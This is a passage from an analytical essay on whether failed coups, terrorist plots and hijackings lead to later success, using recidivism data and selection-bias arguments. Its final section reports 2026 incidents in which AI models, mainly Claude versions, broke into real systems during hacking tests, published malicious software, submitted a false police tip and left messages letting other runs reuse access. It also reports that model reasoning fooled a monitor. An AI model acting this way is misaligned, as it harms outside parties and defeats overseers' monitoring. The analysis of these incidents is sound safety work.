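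Courts are also slow to reach verdicts, which is probably partly why none of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded new offence by November 2024. Among the 286 people who appear in both rounds of the study, the number with a new conviction of any kind rose from 41 in the earlier round, which ended in 2020, to 73 in the later one.

The Belgian study also leaves out 208 people whom courts convicted in their absence. They are hard to track because some have emigrated or died without the authorities knowing. Some may also have kept fighting abroad, in which case the study excludes people who never stopped.

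Reconviction figures leave out anyone who dies in a second attempt. Usman Khan stabbed people in London in November 2019, and Sudesh Amman did the same in February 2020, both after being released from prison sentences for terrorism offences. Police shot both men dead, so neither could be reconvicted. Reconviction rates are so low that counting even a few such cases would raise them noticeably.

Longer follow-up may not find many more returns to terrorism, though, because people who reoffend tend to do so quickly. In Renard's data, the average gap between leaving prison and the next terrorist offence was 23 months and the median was nine, according to Hacker and Pisoiu's *Doing it again* (2024). If that pattern is general, the missing cases are more likely to be people who died, went abroad or escaped detection than people who will return after a decade.

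### Former Guantánamo detainees

The American government reports a much higher rate for the men it held at Guantánamo Bay. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives the latest figures in its *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*, which it declassified in June 2025. The figures cover everyone transferred out of the prison up to 1 October 2024.

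| | Left before 22 January 2009 | Left after that date | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | 532 | 207 | 739 |
| Confirmed return | 122 (22.9%) | 15 (7.2%) | 137 (18.5%) |
| Suspected return | 79 (14.8%) | 18 (8.7%) | 97 (13.1%) |

A return counts as confirmed when most of the available information, such as fingerprints or well-corroborated intelligence, identifies a particular man as directly involved in terrorist activity. A suspected return may be based on a single source or on plausible but unverified reports. Adding the two categories gives 31.7%, but this assumes that every unverified report is true.

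Even the confirmed rate is about seven times the rate of new terrorism convictions in Belgium. ODNI relies on intelligence, which can identify people no court will ever try. It counts membership of a terrorist group, fundraising and recruitment as well as attacks, but not propaganda. Some of the men also went to countries with continuing wars, which ODNI thinks can make a return more likely. Calling it a "return" also assumes that they had been terrorists before, though most had never been tried.

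The rate was 22.9% among men who left before January 2009 and 7.2% among those who left after, when the United States began to attach security conditions to every transfer. ODNI believes that enforcing these conditions probably deterred many of the later group. That is plausible, but these men have also had less time to return, and officials reviewed each remaining detainee's case before deciding what to do with him, so the difference in rates doesn't measure the effect of the conditions alone.

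### Why a study of autobiographies found a rate above 60%

*Returning to the Fight* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2019) draws on 87 autobiographical accounts by members of more than seventy terrorist groups, covering 185 separate periods of involvement in terrorism. In this sample, the rate of recidivism, meaning a return to terrorism after a formal punishment such as prison, was 64.6%. The rate was high in most circumstances but much lower when a whole group had chosen to disarm, which is again consistent with the pattern in Northern Ireland.

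Much of the gap could arise because the sample comes from memoirs. Someone who spent twenty years in and out of an armed group is probably more likely to publish one than someone who raised money for six months, went to prison and then took an ordinary job. Suppose that only 5% of all terrorists return after punishment. If they were 35 times as likely to write a memoir as the rest, they would make up about 65% of memoir writers.

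The figure is even higher if we count periods of involvement instead of people. If nine people take part in terrorism once and a tenth takes part five times, only 10% of the people return, but four of the 14 periods of involvement (29%) are followed by another. The autobiographies cover 185 periods among 87 people, so about 98 of the periods (53%) must have been followed by another.

Sageman (2021), in *On Recidivism*, argues that the sample is unrepresentative and that Altier and colleagues confused a base rate with the percentage of recidivists in a sample. He also questions whether terrorists form a single worldwide population that such a rate could describe.

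Still, selection may not account for all of a 35-fold difference. Memoirs can reveal returns that courts and intelligence agencies missed. They also cover entire careers, often in long conflicts where a former prisoner could easily rejoin his old unit. *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* cites a French study of people who left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011, 60% of whom committed a new terrorist offence after coming home. The true rate for committed fighters could therefore be well above the 1% to 5% that Vande Velde and Mine give as the usual range for convicted terrorists.

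The IRA's arithmetic depends heavily on which of these rates is used. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the plotter tries again after 3% of failures, his chance of ever succeeding is 5.1%, almost the same as with a single try. If he tries again after 65% of failures, it is 13%. Both calculations overstate the plotter's chances, because the studies count any return to terrorism, not just new attacks.

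### Attackers with a terrorism record

Hacker and Pisoiu started instead with attacks, listing 105 by jihadists in the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland between 2014 and 2022, with 133 perpetrators. Twelve of the perpetrators (9%) already had a terrorism conviction, and about a tenth of the attacks involved at least one of these twelve.

The 9% is the share of attackers who had a conviction. A recidivism rate would be the share of convicted terrorists who attacked, which depends on how many of them were free during those years. If there had been 3,000, for instance, the twelve would be 0.4% of them.

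Although only twelve attackers had terrorism convictions, the attacks involving them caused more casualties on average. Four of these 11 attacks (36%) had several perpetrators, compared with 10% of attacks involving people with no criminal record. Hacker and Pisoiu suggest these attackers operated more professionally, though they couldn't establish what part each man played in a group attack. An experienced terrorist might have made the attack deadlier, or a group that was already dangerous might have recruited him.

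The other 121 perpetrators had no terrorism conviction, which limits what longer sentences for convicted terrorists could achieve. Some had been under suspicion before they attacked, but no court had punished any of them for an earlier attempt.

### Whether failed hijackings inspired imitators

New plotters might still be copying earlier ones. Aircraft hijacking is a good test because attempts were frequent for a few years and nearly always made the news. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes) reports 19 hijackings and attempts outside the United States between 1961 and 1967, 174 between 1968 and 1972, and 56 in the following years.

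A wave of hijackings like this looks contagious even if nobody is copying anyone. At the average rate for 1968 to 1972, there was a 94% chance of a new attempt somewhere within thirty days of any given date, compared with only 20% at the average rate for 1961 to 1967. A researcher who combined the two periods would find that hijackings tend to come soon after other hijackings. But that could be because airport security was weak throughout the later period, or because more people had reasons to hijack a plane.

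Comparing what follows successful and failed hijackings helps to distinguish imitation from a general wave. If some outside condition were driving the wave, new attempts should be about equally common after both, since a failed hijacking would be as good a sign of that condition as a successful one. But people deciding whether to copy a hijacker have good reason to care whether he got away with it.

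In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), the sociologist Robert Holden estimated separately how successful and failed hijackings in the United States affected the rate of later attempts. He used a mathematical model in which each hijacking could raise that rate above a background level. Successful hijackings led to more attempts of the same type, whether the hijacker wanted transport or a ransom. Failed hijackings had no detectable effect.

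*Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) studied hijackings worldwide, starting from the idea that would-be hijackers weigh the chance of success, the benefits and the drawbacks. If so, hijackers should try more often after a run of successes and less often when governments make success less likely or punishment more severe. The data covered 1,101 attempts between 1931 and 2003, with the fullest information on the 828 before 1986.

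Dugan and colleagues estimated the hazard of a new attempt from the time between attempts. Their models also included the main measures against hijacking, such as airport metal detectors and a Cuban law that made hijacking a crime. These measures matter to the comparison because weak security can produce a run of successes and also attract new hijackers who know nothing about those successes. Including the measures accounts for sudden changes in security, but not for gradual, unrecorded ones.

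They reached much the same result as Holden. The rate of new attempts rose after a series of hijackings close together in time, but only if those hijackings had succeeded. Two studies with different methods and largely different data therefore found that failures didn't attract a measurable number of imitators. This doesn't show that failures deterred people, since the rate also wouldn't rise if failures had no effect.

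It is less clear that the result applies to terrorist attacks in general. Many hijackers of that era wanted to reach Cuba or collect a ransom, and a failed hijacking got them neither. But a terrorist who wants publicity may get some even from a bomb that fails to explode. Dugan and colleagues also found that the security measures they studied reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists. If terrorists care less about their chances of success, a failure might also do less to discourage their imitators.

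### Plots that stop before an attack

Many plots never get as far as the failed hijackings did. Of the 45 attacks Europol listed in the EU for 2025, just over half were never completed, mostly because the authorities stopped them first. The real share is probably higher because, as Hacker and Pisoiu point out, some foiled plots never become public.

Secrecy should also make imitation less likely, since people can't copy a plot they haven't heard of. A trial may publicise the plot later, but the public then learns mainly how the police caught the plotter. The hijacking studies can't confirm this because they counted only people who had at least tried to take over a plane.

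Most of the American plots that Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson studied involved only one person, which is another reason to expect few direct follow-up attempts. The IRA continued its plan after Magee went to prison, but when police arrest a lone plotter, there may be no organisation to do the same. Any new attempt would then have to come from the same person years later, or from strangers.

In some of those plots, undercover officers had supplied fake weapons, so it is hard to say what would count as a follow-up attempt. A plotter who needed an undercover officer to get a weapon may not be able to get one himself after his release, and he has good reason to distrust the next person who offers.

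Counts of plots alone don't show how often the same people try again. To measure that, researchers would have to match the names in each plot against later plots, find out when each person left prison, and include those who died in a second attempt. They would also have to separate people who had tried to carry out an attack from those who had sent money or posted propaganda, which most of the recidivism studies don't do.

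A new plot soon after a foiled one isn't enough to show imitation without more information. Europol counted 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, or about one every eight days. At that rate, almost any foiled plot will soon be followed by another somewhere in the EU, even if the second plotter has never heard of the first.

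## Why do famous failures that ended in success mislead?

When people ask what follows a failed coup, they think of Hitler more readily than of a data set. He tried to seize power in Munich in 1923, went to prison, and was ruling Germany less than ten years later. A few such cases come up again and again, and they make any failed coup or bombing, or an AI system's failed attempt at something harmful, seem likely to be followed by a successful one.

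| Failure | Later success | Gap | How the success came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler's putsch in Munich, November 1923 | Hitler becomes chancellor, January 1933 | 9 years 2 months | Elections, then appointment by the president |
| Fidel Castro's attack on the Moncada barracks in Cuba, July 1953 | Castro's rebels take power, January 1959 | 5 years 5 months | Guerrilla war |
| Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela, February 1992 | Chávez wins the presidency, December 1998 | 6 years 10 months | Election |
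| Truck bomb at the World Trade Center in New York, February 1993 | Hijackers destroy the towers, September 2001 | 8 years 6 months | Different attackers, using aircraft |

None of these pairs involves the same people succeeding at a later attempt of the same kind. Hitler gave up on coups and decided to seek power through elections after concluding that his movement could not destroy the republic by force without the army and police, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)*.

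Chávez's allies attempted a second coup in November 1992, while he was in prison, but it also failed. A researcher counting coups would record his February attempt as a failure followed nine months later by another, and would not record his election.

Castro comes closest to a true repeat, since he led both campaigns and both were violent. But the second nearly ended within days of his landing in Cuba in December 1956, when the army killed or captured most of the 81 men who came with him. Neither campaign was a coup attempt by Powell and Thyne's definition, because Castro held no position in the Cuban state.

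Treating the 1993 and 2001 World Trade Center attacks as a failure followed by a success depends on calling the 1993 bombing a failure, although it killed six people. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, notes that it could be considered a failure because the bombers presumably intended much greater damage. But he counts an attack as unsuccessful only if it was not carried out, killed none of its targets, or did no significant damage, and the bombing is hard to fit into that category.

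There was some continuity between the two attacks. Ramzi Yousef, who led the 1993 bombing, was in an American prison by 2001, and his uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, planned the second attack. Mohammed later told a tribunal at Guantánamo Bay that he had played a part in at least 30 plots and plans, including plots to assassinate two former American presidents and the pope. He may have been boasting, but if even half of them were real, looking only at the two famous attacks leaves out most of what he tried.

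### Failures that led nowhere

Three other failures were just as dramatic at the time, but the groups behind them never took power. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, and their putsch collapsed within a week. In February 1981 Spanish civil guards under Antonio Tejero stormed the parliament in Madrid and held its members overnight before surrendering. In August 1991 the coup attempt in Moscow lasted three days.

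The failed coups in Algiers and Madrid were both followed by new attempts, which also failed. Two of the Algiers generals, Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, went underground with the OAS, a terrorist organisation that tried to kill de Gaulle, and the police caught both men in 1962. In Spain, the authorities foiled a coup that another group of officers had planned for October 1982.

Whether a failed coup eventually ended in success depends heavily on what counts as success. Vasily Starodubtsev, one of the eight members of the committee that attempted the 1991 coup in Moscow, was elected governor of the Tula region in 1997. If Chávez's election counts as a later success for his failed coup, then Starodubtsev's arguably counts as a very small one.

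These three cases can't be used to estimate a rate either. They were chosen because they led to nothing, just as the other four are famous partly because of what came later. Choosing cases from only one group can make failure look final or look like a first step.

### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

Famous failures that were followed by a success make it easy to confuse the share of successes that had an earlier failure with the share of failures that led to a success. The two shares can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

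Suppose that 1,000 attempts fail, a new attempt follows 30% of them, and 20% of the new attempts succeed. That makes 300 new attempts and 60 successes. Suppose also that 100 other attempts succeed without any earlier failure.

This gives 160 successes, of which 60 (37.5%) came after an earlier failure. But only 60 of the 1,000 failures (6%) led to a success. If the plotters who failed twice kept trying at the same rates, the 6% would rise to about 8%.

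The share of successes that had an earlier failure (37.5%) is a poor guide to the chance that a failure leads to a success (6%), because it also depends on how many attempts succeed the first time. If there had been 10 first-time successes instead of 100, 86% of successes would have had an earlier failure, but a failure would still have had only a 6% chance of leading to a success. A government that has just survived a coup attempt needs to know that chance. A historian who works back from Hitler's dictatorship to the failed coup in Munich is instead looking at a case chosen because it ended in success.

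Memory then distorts the second figure. Suppose people remember half of the failures that led to a success but only 1% of the others.

| | All failures | Failures people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a success | 60 | 30 |
| Did not lead to a success | 940 | About 9 |
| Share that led to a success | 6% | 76% |

Only 6% of failures lead to a success. These people would think that most do, even though everything they remember is true.

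The size of the error depends on how much more memorable the first kind of failure is. In odds form,

remembered odds = true odds × (chance of remembering a failure that led to success / chance of remembering one that did not).

Here the true odds are 60 to 940, or about 1 to 16. The first kind of failure is 50 times as likely to be remembered, so the remembered odds are about 3 to 1.

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the share of all failures that led to a success. Suppose three quarters of the failures that somebody can name did so. If failures that led to a success were 50 times as memorable as the rest, the true share is about 6%. If they were 10 times as memorable, it is 23%, and if they were no more memorable, it is 75%. Nobody seems to have measured this memorability ratio for coups or terrorist plots, so a list of famous cases is compatible with almost any true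 share.

### Why some failures become famous

The 50 is invented, but the ratio is probably well above one. Brodeur (2018), in *The Effect of Terrorism on Employment and Consumer Sentiment*, found that successful terrorist attacks in the United States received more media coverage than failed ones. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns coverage of the attacks themselves and not of earlier failures. But after a success, journalists and historians also look into its origins and find the earlier failure.

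The winners also promote their own earlier failures. The Nazi leadership presented the putsch as heroic, and Nazi Germany observed 9 November, the day the police stopped Hitler's march, as a day of mourning for the marchers who died. Cuba still has a public holiday on 26 July, the date of the attack on the Moncada barracks. If Castro had died in 1956, probably few people outside Cuba would know the barracks' name.

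On 1 October 1923, less than six weeks before Hitler's Munich putsch, a paramilitary force under Bruno Ernst Buchrucker tried to start a coup at Küstrin, east of Berlin. The fortress commander detained him and called in the army. Buchrucker went to prison for treason and never came to power, and few people other than specialists have heard of him.

Küstrin was one of several failed attempts to overthrow the young republic. Right-wing officers and politicians briefly took Berlin in the Kapp putsch of March 1920, and communists rose in central Germany in 1921 and in Hamburg in October 1923. Munich also failed, but it was the only one of the five whose leader later ruled the country, so Munich alone is a misleading guide to the danger of a failed uprising in Germany.

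Data sets can leave out failures too. Dahl found that one American government database of terrorist incidents excluded failed and foiled attacks. His own list has 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. A few became widely known, such as the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but he notes that most attract much less attention.

Governments sometimes publicise failures, which reduces the bias towards remembering those that led to a success. In October 2005 the White House released a list of ten al-Qaeda plots that it said had been disrupted since September 2001. That probably made the ten better known than most foiled plots, although Dahl could still find little information about several of them. If people in the invented example remembered 10% of the failures that led nowhere instead of 1%, the share of remembered failures that led to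 a success would drop from 76% to 24%, which is still four times the true rate.

### What a list of failures is good for

Choosing cases by how they ended is called selection on the outcome. Dahl acknowledges this problem in his study of why plots fail. Many of the plots he examined failed after a tip from the public or the work of an informant. Since he had no successful attacks to compare them with, he couldn't rule out that tips and informants were just as common before successful attacks.

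A list of failures like Dahl's would work well for estimating a renewal rate, though, because that estimate should start with failures and leave out successes. The mistake is to choose among the failures according to what happened later, as someone would by starting with the attacks of September 2001 and looking for a precursor. Following all 176 of Dahl's plots forward for ten years would avoid this, although plots that never became public would still be missing.

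To study causes, researchers need both failures and successes. START's project on jihadist plots was designed for this reason to compare failed and foiled plots with completed and successful ones. START collected 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

### How winners make bad evidence about causes

The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how researchers can go wrong when they study only cases that had the outcome they want to explain. One of her examples was Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which rested mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that foreign pressure, especially military defeat or the threat of invasion, helped cause virtually every revolutionary crisis. Skocpol also examined some countries without revolutions but, as Geddes pointed out, used them to test other parts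 of the theory.

Geddes looked at Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol considered necessary, such as self-governing peasant villages and a landowning class with its own wealth and political power. She searched for every war these countries lost that also brought an invasion or a loss of territory, and checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years.

Geddes found eight such defeats. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution, in 1952. Two more revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a recent defeat. So one in three revolutions followed a defeat, but only one in eight defeats was followed by a revolution. (This leaves out Cuba in 1959, which she treated as an intermediate case.) These two fractions correspond to the two percentages in the invented example.

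Geddes did not claim to have refuted Skocpol. Geddes hadn't chosen her countries at random, and losing a war is a crude measure of the kinds of pressure Skocpol had in mind. But France, Russia and China all had revolutions, so studying only those three could not have shown that defeat without revolution was so common.

The famous failures can also be misleading about whether lenient punishment helps failed plotters win later. Hitler, Castro and Chávez all left prison early, which suggests that it does, but including the other failures leads to a different conclusion.

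| Failed attempt | What happened to the leader | Later ruled the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1923 | Hitler: five-year sentence, free after about 13 months | Yes |
| Moncada, 1953 | Castro: 15-year sentence, free after less than two years | Yes |
| Venezuela, 1992 | Chávez: free after about two years | Yes |
| Küstrin, 1923 | Buchrucker: ten-year sentence, free after four years | No |
| Algiers, 1961 | Salan: life sentence, free after six years | No |
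| Moscow, 1991 | Committee members: less than two years in custody, then an amnesty | No |
| Madrid, 1981 | Tejero: 30-year sentence, free after about 15 years | No |

Early release was also common among the plotters who never came to power. It could still matter, because Hitler could hardly have led an election campaign from prison. But a government can't estimate how much it would gain by keeping failed plotters locked up from the three who came to power, or from a hand-picked list of seven. It would need a full list of failed plotters and the time each one served.

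Geddes also warned that the end date of a case study can affect its conclusion. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961, when it was 10%, down from 33% two years earlier. He suggested that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had.

Censoring causes the same problem for failed coups. A study that stopped in 1929 would have found no successful sequel to the Munich putsch. The famous pairs have no fixed follow-up period, so a success counts however late it comes, and Hitler's came more than nine years after the putsch. Without a cutoff, no failure can count against the pattern, because a success might still follow.

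### Persistence among those who disappeared

Most of the people in the famous pairs refused to give up, which makes persistence look like a recipe for success. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) identified the flaw in applying this reasoning to business. A risky practice may ruin most of the companies that adopt it and make a few very rich. Because only the surviving companies can be observed today, the practice looks profitable even if it did nothing for companies on average.

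Denrell had the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies, according to an article by Krakovsky (2004) for Stanford's business school. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics. Denrell thought that somebody would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly".

Salan also kept trying, as did Tahar Zbiri, the Algerian colonel who turned to assassination attempts after his failed coup. Neither man appears on lists of people who succeeded through persistence.

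Denrell also thinks that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. In Munich, for example, Hitler left his most important hostages with an ally who let them go, hesitated for hours after they turned against him, and then marched about 2,000 people towards armed police. If he had never become chancellor, historians would have little reason to call this anything but incompetence.

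The large study *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed both those who succeeded after failing and those who stopped. It tracked repeated attempts by start-up founders, terrorist organisations, and scientists applying for American medical research grants. It counted a terrorist attack as a success if it killed at least one person, and a group as unsuccessful if it had killed nobody and at least five years had passed since its last failed attack.

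In all three fields, the people or groups who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as those who stopped without succeeding. Yin and colleagues opened an earlier draft with Henry Ford, who went bankrupt twice before founding the Ford Motor Company, and J.K. Rowling, whom twelve publishers turned down. The data include many people who failed just as many times and never succeeded.

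How many succeeded varied a great deal. The figures below come from the part of the study that compared the time between failures.

| | Eventually succeeded | Did not | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applicants | 43,705 | 15,132 | 74% |
| Start-up founders | 2,455 | 16,656 | 13% |
| Terrorist organisations | 446 | 321 | 58% |

The 58% figure for terrorist organisations does not measure the chance that a failed plot leads to a disaster. It counts killing one person as a success, which is far less than the attacks of September 2001, and the data leave out plots that police foiled before launch. The comparison also required a measurable gap between failures, so it probably excludes groups that failed once and gave up.

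Yin and colleagues found early differences between groups that eventually succeeded and those that didn't. The successful groups tended to make their attempts in quicker succession, and their second attempt was better than their first. For terrorist organisations, the difference in timing was weak and not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.094). But a government worried about a particular group would learn more from whether its attacks are speeding up and wounding more people than from its resemblance to a famous case.

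### What the famous cases can show

The famous cases are still useful as counterexamples. After the Munich putsch, *The New York Times* declared that it "definitely eliminates Hitler and his National Socialist followers", as Greenspan recounts in an article for the History channel's website. Even without a base rate, any one of Hitler, Castro and Chávez is enough to refute the claim that a humiliating failure always finishes a movement.

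A single case can also reveal a method that nobody was guarding against. Hitler's later career showed that a leader who had failed to take power by force might take it through elections and then abolish them. Geddes thought that studies of cases chosen by outcome were ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting hypotheses, but she objected to using the same cases to test those hypotheses.

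Collier and Mahoney (1996) warn in *Insights and Pitfalls* that arguments about selection bias sometimes get bogged down in misunderstandings about the outcome under study. That could easily happen with Munich. Hitler never attempted another coup, so the case is a misleading guide to how often a failed coup leads to a successful one. But it is relevant to whether a failed plotter can come to power by some other means, which may matter more to the people he would rule.

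The best argument for dwelling on famous cases is that the harm that follows them can be so large. Hitler's rise was followed by so much more harm than any of the other failed risings against the republic that the others would barely affect the average harm. If one failure in a thousand led to harm on that scale, it could still deserve more attention than the other 999 together.

This is right, but the rate still affects what to do. Suppose taking a precaution after each failure does one unit of harm and halves the chance that the failure leads to a success. At the true rate of 6%, the precaution prevents a success after three in every hundred failures, so it is worth taking if a success would do more than about 33 units of harm. Someone who believed the remembered rate of 76% would think it worth taking if a success would do more than about 2.6 units of harm.

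For a harm of 1,000 units, both calculations favour the precaution, so the distorted memory does no damage. For a harm of 10 units, the distorted memory leads to a precaution whose burden is greater than the harm it prevents. Precautions against coups can also be much more burdensome than they look, because rulers use failed coups as an excuse for repression, as Daniel arap Moi did in Kenya after 1982. The stakes argument therefore justifies light precautions after almost any serious failure, but burdensome ones only where a success would be catastrophic.

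High stakes are no reason to believe that a particular failure will lead to a success. In the invented example, 94% of failures don't, however terrible the successes that follow the other 6%. High stakes also don't make failures the best place to look for danger. Of the 160 successes, 100 had no earlier failure, so a government that took the precaution only after failures would prevent about 30 successes, but none of those 100.

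## When an AI system is caught misbehaving, does it happen again?

The three kinds of renewal used for coups and terrorist plots have rough counterparts in AI. Same-actor renewal is another incident with the same trained model. Same-group renewal is an incident with a later model from the same developer, and same-setting renewal is an incident with any developer's model put to a similar use.

AI and human cases differ most on repeat attempts by the same actor. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each copy normally starts with no memory of what the others did. A new incident may therefore come from a copy with no memory of the first. It is closer to another draw from the same urn in Heckman's example, where no draw affects the next.

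In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven AI models in 122 runs of hacking exercises. In ten of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did this in none of their 44 runs.

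If the runs were independent, a rate of nine in 43 would give a 90% chance of at least one more such run in the next ten, and a rate of one in 35 would give a 25% chance. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages telling others working on the same exercise how to reuse the accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used them. A copy can therefore sometimes continue an earlier attempt that it has no memory of.

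The rate also depends heavily on the situation. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests, it found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, while Anthropic's could get out only through a configuration error, which probably explains most of the difference. Even at that rate, another 100,000 runs under the same conditions would produce about four more break-ins. For an unchanged model in constant use, r is close to 1, as in the IRA's arithmetic, whether or not the model is determined to break in.

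### What stops plotters, and what could stop a model

Most human plotters stop because they go to prison or die. For an AI model, the nearest counterpart to prison is restricting what it can reach. AISI ended every run of the exercise within an hour of the first alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models. A developer can simultaneously restrict every copy it runs, which no police force can do to every member of a terrorist group.

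A restricted model can keep testing its restrictions, just as prisoners can still attack people inside the prison. In a September 2026 assessment of several break-ins by its models, Anthropic examined what would have happened if a filter had been refusing dangerous actions. The filter would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's. After a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking. Anthropic ran only a few of these replays, but they are the closest its assessment comes to measuring whether a model tries again after a failure.

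Deleting a model would permanently rule out another attempt by the same actor, provided nobody else had a copy. It would not prevent misbehavior by the model's successors, which the developer trains by similar methods, just as Magee's arrest did not end the IRA's campaign. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed or paused some training and releases after the summer's incidents, but that neither was stopping.

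A ruler can purge people he distrusts, but he cannot change them the way retraining can change a model. Developers can also remove the training tasks that rewarded the bad behaviour.

Deterrence has the weakest counterpart in AI systems. A would-be hijacker could read that the last hijacker had failed, but a model can learn from another model's failure only through training or material it finds while working. Penalties in training may also teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

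Publicity about AI misbehavior might even lead later models to imitate it. Anthropic believes that its models' blackmail threats in earlier tests originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, news reports about misbehaving AI could affect later models that train on them, though this is conjecture and Anthropic has not measured it.

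### The incidents of 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds: exploiting a flaw in outside software, submitting a sensitive form, accessing restricted or paid-for data, and bypassing limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

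The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited several things, including creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

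The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing its training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

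The break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September were more serious. Four Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking tests after a configuration error left them connected to the internet:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
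- An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped once it recognised that its target was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping, and it broke into an outsider's machine.

None of these incidents shows what happens after a developer has caught a model misbehaving. The false tip, the runs at AISI and the four sets of break-ins all took place before Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. Listing the incidents by date of discovery would therefore make the earliest one look like a repeat.

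There may be other cases that nobody has found. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four. But when it tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

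The suspension of internet access also makes the next few months hard to interpret. If there are no new incidents, that would mainly reflect a lack of opportunity, as it did during Magee's years in custody.

### Whether later models repeat the behaviour

Developers publish a report called a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. After the July incidents, Anthropic built new tests with the auditing software it uses for its system cards, and ran them on eight models. One test was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going beyond its permitted scope. Another set programming and engineering tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

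| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the test environment fell with each new Opus model and disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Severely harmful acts, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, also fell sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but they were more common in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.6. The newest models look much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the models before it. Small differences between models may mean little, though, because the auditing software is designed to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doubts that the tests rank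 its models precisely.

A third behaviour, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, fell, returned and fell again. It includes explaining away a rule or evidence of danger that stands in the way of finishing a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score was about 2.4 for the model Mythos Preview, about 4 for Mythos 5, and below 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

A decision about training probably contributed to the return. Anthropic had developed impossible tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

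In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained Mythos 5 with an average score of 5.2 and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that training can reduce the behaviour. It doesn't show how much harm leaving out the original tasks did, because the later set was broader.

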